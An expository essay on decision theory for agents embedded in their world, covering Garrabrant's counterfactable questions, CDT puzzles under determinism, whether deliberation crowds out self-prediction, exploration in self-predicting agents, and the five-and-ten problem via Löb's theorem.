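In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tries to define which parts of a model we can change in a well-defined way. He starts with a finite set of possible worlds and no variables. We can think of a variable as a question with exactly one answer in each world. A *factorization* is a set of these questions, called factors. Each factor has at least two possible answers, and every combination of the factors' answers picks out exactly one world.

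The *history* of a question X is the smallest set of factors whose answers together settle X. Garrabrant calls X *counterfactable* if the converse also holds, so that the answer to X settles every factor in its history. In symbols,

X = ⋁h(X),

where h(X) is the history of X, and ⋁ combines several questions into a single, more detailed one.

For example, suppose there are four possible worlds, in which the warehouse floor is dry or wet and the robot takes the ramp or the lift. We can use the floor's condition and the route as the factors. The history of "Which route does the robot take?" contains only the route, and the answer determines the route, so the question is counterfactable. If the floor is wet and the robot takes the lift, we can change its route to the ramp and leave the floor wet.

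Suppose the operator's habit is to take the ramp on dry days and the lift on wet ones. The question "Does the robot follow the operator's habit?" has both factors in its history, but its answer doesn't determine either one. If the robot takes the lift on a wet floor, it is following the habit. We could change this by having it take the ramp or by making the floor dry, and the model gives us no reason to prefer either, so the question isn't counterfactable. Garrabrant similarly contrasts natural concepts, such as a symbol's colour, with artificial ones that mix its colour with its number.

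He also defines a weaker condition. A question X is counterfactable *relative to* W, where W is what the agent cares about, if the further details in X's history are irrelevant to W once we know the answer to X. A robot that cares only about breaking the habit doesn't need to know how it would break it, but it would need to know if it also cared whether the floor is dry.

Garrabrant uses the same tools to define when an agent observes a fact, in the sense that it can take the fact as given. The agent's choice must have no bearing on whether the fact holds, and if the fact doesn't hold, the choice must also have no bearing on anything the agent cares about. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent can see the money but doesn't observe it in this sense, because its choice has a bearing on what the predictor put in the boxes.

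The definition depends on the chosen factorization, and Garrabrant describes this part of his work as speculative. If the factors are the route and the floor, taking the ramp is a well-defined change. But a physicist's factors might be the positions and velocities of all the particles at some early time. In a deterministic world, a vast number of early arrangements would lead the robot to take the ramp. "The robot takes the ramp" would then not be counterfactable, and we would have to specify which of these pasts we meant.

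### Bets on the laws and the past

Laws of nature are deterministic if they and the initial conditions of the universe together settle everything that happens. If the robot takes the lift in such a world, it could have taken the ramp only if a law had failed or the initial conditions had been different. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the difficulty as a conflict between four plausible claims:

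1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have failed.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen differently, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would both have been true, then so would anything that follows from them together.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that if you had chosen differently, everything that is actually true would still have been true, including that you made your actual choice. This contradicts claim 3. David Lewis rejected claim 1. He thought that a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have occurred shortly before the choice. Cian Dorr rejects claim 2. He thinks the past would have been different all the way back, but only in tiny ways.

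Ahmed turned this into an objection to CDT with a series of bets. In Gallow's version of one of them, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever occurs. She has to choose one of two bets:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the laws | $10 | $0 |
| Bet against the laws | $1 | $11 |

She is certain that the first bet would win her $10 and that the second would win her only $1. But suppose she evaluates the bets with Lewis's counterfactuals. If she is going to bet on the laws, she will get $10, but betting against them would have taken a miracle, so she would have got $11. If she is going to bet against the laws, she will get $1, but betting on them would have taken a miracle, so she would have got nothing. Betting against the laws is $1 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it however likely she thinks she is to take either bet, and she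 ends up with $1 when she could be certain of $10.

If we reject claim 2 instead, the same reasoning tells an agent who is certain of the initial conditions to bet against them. If we reject claim 3, all options are equally good, because nothing would depend on her choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids the problem because the agent is certain that there is no miracle whichever bet she takes.

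*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) discusses another of Ahmed's cases, in which a scientist must endorse or deny a deterministic theory at the end of a paper. She is almost certain that the theory is true, and she cares only about being right. With Lewis's counterfactuals, if she would be right to endorse the theory, she would also be right to deny it. Suppose first that the theory is true and she endorses it. Denying it would have taken a miracle, which would have violated the theory's laws and made the denial correct. Now suppose that she denies it, but endorsing it would have been right. Then the theory allows her to endorse it, given the actual past. Because the theory is deterministic, it allows only one choice given that past, so if it were true, she would be endorsing it. She is denying it, so the theory is false and she is right. Denying the theory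 is therefore at least as likely to be right as endorsing it, and CDT permits denying it however good the evidence for it is.

### Elga's argument

Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* generalises the problem to every theory that uses a supposition function to get from P to P_A. The structure of the argument can be shown with an agent who presses a left or a right button. Let L be a deterministic theory. Let H be the claim that the past was of a kind that, given L, leads her to press left. Then L and H together imply that she presses left, and L and not-H together imply that she presses right. We can give her two problems without changing her probabilities:

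- **The law question:** Pressing left says that L is true, and pressing right says that it is false. She cares only about giving the right answer.
- **The Newcomb problem:** She gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus for pressing right. Her choice has no influence on the past, so pressing right is better by the amount of the bonus whether or not H is true.

If she is confident of L, causal decision theorists would like her to press left in the law question. They would also like her to press right in the Newcomb problem, however small the bonus. No supposition function can require both:

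1. For pressing right to be the better choice with any bonus, P_left(H) can't be greater than P_right(H).
2. If she presses left, L implies H. So P_left(L) is at most P_left(H).
3. If she presses right, L implies not-H. So P_right(L) is at most 1 − P_right(H).
4. Adding steps 2 and 3 and using step 1, P_left(L) + P_right(L) is at most 1.
5. But pressing left is the better answer to the law question only if P_left(L) is greater than 1 − P_right(L), which means that the sum has to be more than 1.

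EDT gives L a high probability under both suppositions, so it answers the law question correctly. But under EDT, pressing left is strong evidence for H, so the agent gives up the bonus in the Newcomb problem. Standard CDT gives H the same probability under both suppositions. If that probability is 0.5, L has a probability of at most 0.5 under each supposition, even if the agent is almost certain of L. Pressing left is then no better than pressing right in the law question.

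### What the replies give up

Some philosophers respond that these bets aren't genuine decisions, or are too strange for our judgements about them to be reliable. Williamson and Sandgren answer that Newcomb's problem is also far-fetched, and that causal decision theorists still want their theory to handle it.

Williamson and Sandgren suggest allowing the nearest world to be impossible. If the scientist had denied the theory, the laws and the past would both have been the same, even though together they imply that she endorses it. Endorsing the theory is then right exactly when the theory is true, so CDT tells her to endorse it if she thinks it more likely true than false. Their proposal avoids Elga's conclusion by rejecting step 3, because L, H and pressing right can all be true in an impossible world.

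One drawback is that we need a rule for which impossible worlds are near. Without one, the nearest world where the scientist doesn't endorse the theory might be one where she both endorses it and doesn't, and is still right. Williamson and Sandgren therefore require impossibilities to be as few and as local as they can be. Another drawback is that the agent must assign utilities to worlds that contain contradictions.

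Alternatively, they suggest, the scientist's claim is about the laws of the *actual* world. If she had denied the theory, a miracle would have occurred, but the theory would still be true of the actual world, so she would have been wrong. This reading doesn't require impossible worlds. But someone could stipulate that the bet is about the laws of whatever world would result from her choice. Williamson and Sandgren reply that the resulting decision problem isn't coherent, because the states would then depend on what she does.

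In separate work, Sandgren and Williamson propose that agents should give no weight to outcomes that could come about only if a law failed. In the table above, this removes the $11 and the $0, so the agent bets on the laws. But if she were certain of this, she would have no outcomes left to average for the other bet.

Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Predetermination*, combines causal and evidential reasoning. He evaluates an option by looking at possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her choice doesn't affect is as it actually is. She has to assume that such a world exists. In a deterministic setting, she can sometimes infer something about the past from this assumption. Standard CDT doesn't let her use such inferences to evaluate an option.

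Melissa Fusco defends CDT against Elga in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. She questions whether the agent should use the same suppositional probabilities in both problems, since an option's value under CDT can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to take it. For example, if the agent is sure that she will press left and sure of L, she is also sure of H. Under the standard theory, pressing left then ties with pressing right in the law question, so the true answer is permissible but not mandatory.

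Calum McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* starts from the fact that people hold different things fixed in different contexts. An agent could then hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws, and the past fixed when she bets on the past. She would no longer have a single supposition function for all problems, so Elga's argument wouldn't apply. But the theory then needs an account of which context a given decision creates.

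Gallow accepts claims 1 to 3 and rejects claim 4. He models the bet on the laws with three variables: which bet the agent takes, whether a miracle occurs and how much she wins. Her choice has no causal influence on whether a miracle occurs, so changing the choice doesn't change that variable. In this model, she would have won $1 if she had bet against the laws. A second model gives the same result for the bet on the initial conditions. Gallow doesn't allow a single model to include the choice, the miracle and the initial conditions, because he requires every combination of values to be possible, and a different choice with the same laws and initial conditions is impossible. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same.

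Gallow must also give up strong centring, which the proof of Fusco's collapse lemma assumes. In the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz (2023) sees no independent motivation for giving it up and raises ten further objections.

In one of them, someone will toss a coin gently with the left hand if the agent bets on heads, and vigorously with the right if she doesn't. She doesn't bet, and the coin lands heads. Schwarz doubts that she would have won if she had bet, since it would have been a different toss. But the simplest model holds the result fixed and implies that she would have won. Gallow replies in the comments that this model is incorrect, because the choice of hand affects the toss and so her bet influences how the coin lands.

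In another objection, the laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, a value of 1 leads to some well-known event and to the agent not betting that it never happened. If the value had been 0, the event would not have happened and she would have made the bet. Schwarz builds a model with variables for the initial conditions, whether the laws have this general form, the bet and its result. The model leaves out the constant's value, so every combination of the variables' values is possible and Gallow's rules seem to allow the model. It implies that if she had bet that the event never happened, she would have won.

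Schwarz's last objection is the most serious for an expected utility maximiser. Suppose an agent is confident that the laws never fail and that her beliefs about the initial conditions are true. One deal pays her $1 if the laws never fail and costs her $1 if they ever do. A second deal pays her $1 if her beliefs about the initial conditions are true and costs her $1 if they aren't. On Gallow's theory, she should accept each deal. A single deal combining the two pays $2 if she is right about both, costs $2 if she is wrong about both, and otherwise pays nothing. It should be just as attractive, but evaluating it requires a model with variables for both the laws and the initial conditions, which Gallow doesn't allow. The expected utility rule needs a probability for every combination of facts that affects the payoff, and Gallow's theory doesn't supply those probabilities for the combined deal.

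## Agents that can predict their own choice

An agent that can model its own circuits may work out which action it will take before it has finished deciding. If it becomes certain of that action, the conditional probabilities given its other options are undefined. Some philosophers think this difficulty can't arise, because nobody can deliberate about an action and predict it at the same time. The philosopher Isaac Levi summarized this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

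Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two versions of the thesis that an agent can't predict a choice while deliberating about it. The weak thesis says that the agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of its options, and the strong thesis says that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi applies both theses only to the current choice, and allows an agent to predict its later choices as it would predict anyone else's.

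The weak thesis, as Rabinowicz states it, would keep P(o and A)/P(A) well defined for every option. But *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends the weaker claim that every option must remain a serious possibility for the agent. An event can have probability 0 and still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but a sequence in which it doesn't is still possible. So under Levi's version P(A) can still be 0, which leaves the ratio undefined.

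The strong thesis affects more than the options themselves. If an event E is more likely given A than given not-A, the agent's probabilities for E also fix its probability for A:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

In Egan's Murder Lesion case, for example, Mary's probability of having the lesion is 0.1 overall, 0.9 given that she shoots, and about 0.011 given that she doesn't. The formula then gives her a 0.1 probability of shooting. If the strong thesis is true, she can't have all three lesion probabilities, and causal decision theory (CDT) needs the overall one to evaluate shooting. Evidential decision theory (EDT) needs only the probabilities given each option. Rabinowicz suggests that an evidentialist could therefore accept the strong thesis, provided that an agent can have conditional probabilities without having probabilities for the conditions.

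### The betting argument

The main argument for the strong thesis relies on a traditional way of measuring probabilities. Suppose an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Its betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and on this view that is also the probability it assigns to rain.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for bets on one's own choice. Suppose an agent values reading a book at 10 and going for a walk at 6. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she walks would gain her 5, making walking worth 11, so she should take the bet and walk. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize but would gain her only 2, making walking worth 8, so she should decline the bet and read. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the ratio, so no ratio can serve as her probability of walking.

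Levi's argument can be illustrated with the warehouse robot, for which the lift is worth 0.825 and the ramp 0.6:

1. If the robot has a probability for taking the lift, it equals the robot's betting rate, which is the largest share of a prize that it would pay for a bet on taking the lift.
2. If someone offers it such a bet while it is choosing, it has four options: the lift or the ramp, each with or without the bet.
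3. Suppose the prize is 1 and the bet also costs 1. Taking the lift with the bet is worth 0.825 + 1 − 1 = 0.825. This is as good as the lift alone and better than the ramp, so the robot should be willing to pay the full value of the prize.
4. Its betting rate for the lift is therefore 1, which makes it certain that it will take the lift.
5. If it is certain that it won't take the ramp, the ramp isn't one of its options.
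6. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, so the principles of rational choice never rule anything out.

Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable. He accepts the other steps, so he denies that the robot should have a probability for taking the lift that also works as a betting rate.

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument requires the agent to be certain that she will walk if she takes the bet. She would then have to be certain of her own rationality, which would let her rule out her inferior options and so contradict the weak thesis. One could reply that she only needs to think she will probably walk if she takes the bet. The offer of the bet then makes walking more probable, and a betting rate can't measure a probability that changes whenever someone offers the bet. But a bet on a walk next week would also give her a reason to take that walk, so this reply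 might rule out predictions of future actions too.

He argues against Levi that an agent who is willing to choose a package need not be willing to choose each part of it. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Likewise, the robot may want the lift together with the bet, but it wouldn't pay the full prize for the bet alone if there were any chance that it would then take the ramp.

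Levi replies that there is no reason for this doubt, because "take the bet and take the lift" is one of the robot's options, and an agent can be sure of carrying out whichever option it chooses. If the robot considers the bet separately, it is treating its route as outside its control, and so isn't deliberating about the route.

Their positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting rates for its current options, and concludes that probabilities need not correspond to betting rates. Levi accepts that an agent could consistently assign probabilities to its options without using them to bet, but he thinks such probabilities would be useless for deliberation.

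Rabinowicz also describes an unusual arrangement that would still connect these probabilities to bets. The agent agrees to a price and a prize with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell the bet. Suppose the price is 70 and the prize is 100. Buying is worth 100 × P(A) − 70, and selling is worth 70 − 100 × P(A). An agent that judges the deal by its worse side will accept only if P(A) is exactly 0.7, because otherwise one side has a negative value. The deal gives it no motive to do or avoid A. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely this uncertain about which side of a bet they will be on.

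### What action probabilities are for

Spohn also gave a simpler argument, that a decision maker takes the option she likes best, however probable it is, so action probabilities have no role in the decision. The expected utility formula partly supports him, since P(A) doesn't appear in it.

Rabinowicz replies that action probabilities can help an agent decide which options to consider closely. The agent has little reason to study an option that looks bad and that it is unlikely to choose. Action probabilities can also explain why some deliberations never settle. In the standard example, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is waiting for him there. The more the man inclines towards Damascus, the more likely it is that Death is in Damascus, so the other city looks better. As he inclines towards the other city, Damascus starts to look better again.

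James Joyce goes further and argues that agents need action probabilities. Liu and Price (2019) set out his reasoning in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. An agent who sees an action as under her control believes that she will do it if she decides to. As one option starts to look best, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it. Her belief helps to make itself true, so her growing confidence is also evidence that she is right, though in most cases this way of forming beliefs would be wishful thinking. Joyce concludes that a free agent may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do.

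He also holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* points out an exception. Someone who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to care how likely she or others thought she was to do A. This makes the earlier prediction part of the outcome she cares about, but doesn't put P(A) into the formula.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hajek (2016) argues that the strong thesis's consequences should worry even its supporters. If deliberating agents had no probabilities for their options, they would have gaps in their beliefs every day, and these gaps would cause trouble for the ratio definition of conditional probability and for decision theory. For example, suppose Hajek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he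 can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. His probabilities would also vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, although he had learned nothing to justify either change. Meanwhile, an onlooker who knew less about him could keep making predictions.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common. They imagine a detective, Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Saying that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. They suggest that deliberating is a similar kind of updating, which takes time.

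They also think that much of the dispute is about words. In the framework of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, degrees of belief are whatever explains an agent's choices among bets. A bet on the agent's current choice only adds a reward to one of the options, so it reveals no degree of belief, and the strong thesis holds. But an agent might carry a phone that predicts his behaviour from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the phone as part of the agent, he has probabilities for his options even while he deliberates.

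They want to save the part of the thesis about how a deliberating agent finds out what she will do. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally consider the weather, not your own psychology. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally consider what to do. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. While you are deciding, the second question repeats the first. You can know the answer, but you learn it by deciding, not by studying what you have ordered before.

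This is a plausible account of deliberation, but it doesn't prevent anyone from having the other kind of evidence. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that deliberation complicates prediction without excluding it. In her main example, from Berislav Marušić, someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a variant, she is sure to train, but entry is by a lottery that she has a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker would offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the runner would be mistaken to treat them alike, because in the first case she can decide not to give up. The 30% figure can still help her, for example by prompting her to find people to train with.

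The expected utility rule treats the two cases more alike than Vavova suggests. Most of the training happens after the runner signs up, and even Levi accepts that agents can predict their later choices. The value of signing up should therefore include the chance that she will give up. The only dispute is whether she can predict her choice to sign up.

A designer can build a machine that predicts its own current choice. Liu and Price describe a creature that tosses an internal coin to decide where to go and estimates the result while the coin is in the air. Another creature must unplug its processor and toss it as the coin, so it can't estimate anything until the toss is over. An AI system could resemble either, depending on how it is built. If it resembles the first, the strong thesis is at most a recommendation that its designers keep the prediction out of the decision.

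### An agent that knows its own program

Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Suppose the warehouse robot runs a deterministic program, knows the program and its inputs, and is certain that its hardware works. The program's output then follows logically from what the robot is certain of. If the program returns "lift", an ideal probabilistic reasoner assigns probability 1 to taking the lift and 0 to taking the ramp. Under EDT, the ramp's probability of success is 0/0, as noted earlier.

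Demski and Garrabrant point out that the problem remains for real machines. These machines can't work out every logical consequence of what they know, but they may still work out their own actions.

The robot's choice then depends on how its program handles an undefined value. Suppose the program skips any option whose value is undefined. If the robot predicts that it will take the lift, only the lift has a value, so it takes the lift. If it predicts that it will take the ramp, it likewise takes the ramp. Either prediction makes itself true, so the robot may take the ramp even though the ramp succeeds only 60% of the time and the lift 82.5%.

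Imaging and interventions avoid dividing by the probability of the action, but both need extra information supplied in advance. Imaging needs the nearest worlds where the agent takes the ramp, and interventions need a causal model with an action variable. An agent that has only a probability function needs another solution.

### Conditional probability without division

One remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. P(C | A) can then have a value even when P(A) is zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi both developed theories of this kind. Ramsey likewise thought that people could have a degree of belief in q given p without having a definite degree of belief in p.

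In these theories, a rule of multiplication replaces the ratio definition:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A).

If P(A) is positive, we can divide by it and get the usual ratio. If P(A) is zero, the rule reduces to 0 = 0 × P(C | A), which is true whatever P(C | A) is. The robot may therefore assign the ramp a 0.6 chance of success, or 0, or 1. It could also be certain that the building will collapse if it takes the ramp, without violating the rule.

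The robot now has an estimate for the ramp, but nothing ensures that the estimate is sensible. In the second warehouse described earlier, the ramp succeeds 84% of the time and the lift 72.5%. A robot that gives the ramp a 10% chance of success will always take the lift there. It will correctly predict that it takes the lift, and nothing it observes will ever conflict with its low estimate for the ramp.

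It is also unclear what else the robot should suppose when it supposes that it takes the ramp. Taking the ramp contradicts its belief that it runs this particular program on working hardware, so it has to give up part of that belief. It could suppose that it has a different program or that its hardware has failed, and these suppositions may lead to very different predictions.

### Background noise

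Another common suggestion is that a real agent can never be certain of its action. It may know its program perfectly, but it can't be sure that the hardware will run it correctly. Every action then has a positive probability, so the ratio is always defined.

Demski and Garrabrant answer with an example of an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left of two paths. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would also make it do badly in many other ways. As a numerical example, suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 if the agent is working properly and −100 if it is damaged. Damage has a probability of 0.001 and always sends the agent right.

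If the undamaged agent always goes left, then it goes right only when it is damaged, so the right path has an evidential value of −100. The left path is worth 5, so the agent goes left. Its probabilities are accurate only because it acts on them. Including the rare accidents, it averages about 4.9, while an agent that always went right would average 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89.

An intervention would give the correct value for going right, 9.89, because the probability of damage stays at 0.001 under do(right). But the agent can't tell from its conditional probabilities that damage causes going right and not the other way round. And if the agent could check its circuits and be sure they were intact, the probability of going right would be zero again.

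Noise therefore makes the conditional probability well defined, but the rare cases that define it may be malfunctions. (For agents that reason by formal proof, a little uncertainty also often fails to block spurious proofs about the actions they reject.)

### Exploration

The agent needs some cases in which it goes right while working properly. It can create them by exploration, which means deliberately taking actions that look inferior with some small probability. Suppose the undamaged agent normally goes left but goes right at random with a fixed probability:

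| Exploration rate | P(right and undamaged) | P(right and damaged) | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | −100 |
| 1% | 0.00999 | 0.001 | about 0 |
| 5% | 0.04995 | 0.001 | about 7.8 |

With 5% exploration, for example, the value of going right is (0.04995 × 10 − 0.001 × 100) / 0.05095 ≈ 7.8. This is more than 5, so the agent should change its habit. Once it normally goes right and explores by going left, the value of going right rises to about 9.9, and the agent keeps the new habit.

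An exploration rate of 1% is too low, because about one in eleven trips to the right is still due to damage, so going right appears to be worth nothing. Going right looks better than going left only when the rate is above about 2.1%. Below that, an agent can persist in either habit. An agent that already goes right will correctly value the right path at about 9.9, while an otherwise identical agent that goes left will correctly value it at less than 5.

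After the agent has switched, exploring 5% of the time also loses it 5 units on one trip in twenty, or about 0.25 per trip. Exploration works best when the agent faces similar choices many times and can survive its mistakes. An agent that has only one chance to choose a path can't first collect a record of its own random choices.

### Why the agent must not foresee its exploration

Exploration helps only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Suppose the agent uses a list of random numbers in its memory to decide when to explore, and it can read the list. On a day when it isn't exploring, it knows this, and it concludes that if it goes right, it must be damaged. Going right therefore has a value of −100 again, however often the agent explores on other days.

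Learning from experience has the same weakness. An agent that knows when it is exploring can treat exploration as a separate situation. It may learn that the right path is worth 10 when it is exploring and still expect disaster from taking that path otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent must be unable to tell when it is exploring, since exploration may be its only source of data about some actions.

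One proposed rule has the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. For example, if it gives going right a probability below 5%, it goes right, so a confident prediction that it will go left is always false.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a rebel, Bob, who behaves in a similar way. A machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob avoids any action he is told has a probability of at least 50% and performs any action he is told has a lower one. If the machine has to show Bob its prediction, it can't both predict him accurately and leave him free to rebel. The post compares this to the halting problem, where no tester can be right about every program because a program can do the opposite of what the tester predicts. Demski and Garrabrant's rule gives the agent a milder form of Bob's rebelliousness,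 so that its predictions of itself leave every action open.

### The security guard

Exploration can lead to the wrong policy even when it is unpredictable and the agent learns from it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code, and she wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. She may not be able to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a single lapse.

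Suppose the job is worth 100 and stealing something would add 20. An agent that is normally honest gets the job. It usually earns 100, but on the rare occasions when it steals at random, it gets 120. From this record, it estimates that stealing is worth 120 and honesty 100, so under the expected utility rule it should steal. But if stealing becomes its normal behaviour, the interviewer sees this and turns it down, so it gets nothing.

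The record is accurate about what happened. Exploration changed the agent's action but not the habits the interviewer was looking at. The agent learned what an occasional theft leads to for an honest guard, and it used that result to estimate the value of being a thief. It may not discover the mistake by exploring further, because nobody will hire it and it won't have another chance to work honestly.

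Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor can foresee the agent's habits but not its random choices. Suppose the predictor is always right about habits. A habitual one-boxer gets $1,000,000, and on the rare occasions when it randomly takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000. It learns that two-boxing is better and changes its habit. It then usually gets $1,000, but gets nothing when it randomly takes only the opaque box, so two-boxing still looks better by $1,000. An agent that follows EDT but learns its conditional probabilities in this way will therefore take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

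A causal decision theorist could accept this result, since the contents of the boxes don't depend on a random choice. She could also say that the guard's record is right about the shift, because by then the guard has the job and stealing adds 20. But before the interview, she too would want the guard to be honest, since its honesty affects whether it gets hired. To learn this from exploration, the guard would have to choose its whole policy at random before the interview and let the interviewer see it. The honest policy would then earn 100 and the thieving policy nothing.

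## The five-and-ten problem and the Troll Bridge

An agent that knows its own program and the program that determines its payoff could choose an action without using probabilities. It could look for mathematical proofs of what each action leads to and take the action with the best proven result. For such a proof-based agent, a proof of "if I do A, I get x" replaces P_A. Proof-based agents are much simpler than any real decision maker, but we can check every step of their reasoning and see exactly where it goes wrong.

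### Agents that act on proofs

These agents usually reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express claims such as "this program returns 5" and "PA proves this sentence". PA is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. If it did, it would prove every sentence, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

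Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* gives a deliberately simple example. Someone offers an agent chocolate if it says "yes" and nothing if it says "no". The agent says "yes" if it can prove that "yes" leads to chocolate, and otherwise says "no". This follows directly from the terms of the offer, so the agent can prove it and says "yes". Now suppose that only "no" earns the chocolate. As long as PA is consistent, the agent can't prove that "yes" leads to chocolate, so it says "no" and gets the chocolate.

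### Löb's theorem

The notation □X means "PA proves X". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves "if □X, then X", then PA also proves X.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if □X, then X" only for sentences X that it can already prove, even though the conditional only means that a PA proof of X can be trusted. If PA could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it would also prove "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", and so, by the theorem, 0 = 1 itself. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

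The proof of Löb's theorem uses three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves it. PA can verify this fact about itself. And PA knows that whatever follows from provable sentences by a simple "if, then" step is provable too. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L, which PA can show to be equivalent to "if □L, then X". It goes as follows:

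1. Assume that PA proves "if □X, then X".
2. Reasoning inside PA, suppose □L. Then PA proves "if □L, then X", because that is equivalent to L. PA also proves □L. So PA proves X, which means □X.
3. By step 1, X follows. PA has therefore proved "if □L, then X".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and hence also □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, PA proves X.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. It proposes two replacements that avoid this.

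Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself. If there is a proof that both copies cooperate, each copy finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this implication from the programs, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and both copies cooperate.

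### Why the agent takes five dollars

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its universe as two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
A():  search for proofs of statements of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
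      if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The universe pays whatever the agent takes. It looks as though the agent should never find a proof that favours the $5, and so should take the $10 by default. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument is:

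1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent will find a proof with x greater than y, so it returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In classical logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the code of the two programs, so PA can prove "if □S, then S".
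7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Strictly speaking, "has a proof" in step 1 must mean "has a proof short enough for the agent to find." Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches in 2016.

The agent can also prove that it would get $10 if it took the $10. This doesn't contradict S, because A() isn't 10, which makes both "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" true. The agent still takes the $5, since the program returns 5 as soon as it finds any proof in which the $5 gives the higher payoff. The argument would also work if the larger bill were worth $1,000.

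The claim that the $10 bill yields nothing is a spurious counterfactual. *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines these as unduly low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the $10. Further thought doesn't correct the error, because S is a theorem, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10.

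A similar failure occurs in agents that use probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers a logical inductor, a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a market among betting programs called traders. A trader with enough money can make an action look bad by betting that it would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader never loses the bet and can do the same in the next round.

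### Taking the first short proof

The agent above takes $10 by default and takes $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a more even-handed agent, which takes the better option according to the first proof it finds about both of them. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, since there is a very short proof that each bill pays its face value.

This works only if the sensible proof is shorter than the spurious one. Suppose the universe pays the $5 at once, but runs a very long calculation before paying the $10, and the calculation always ends in the payment. A sensible proof has to establish how the calculation ends, but a spurious proof can skip this step because the only fact it needs about the $10 is that the agent won't take it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the shortest proof will be spurious if the universe is hard enough to predict.

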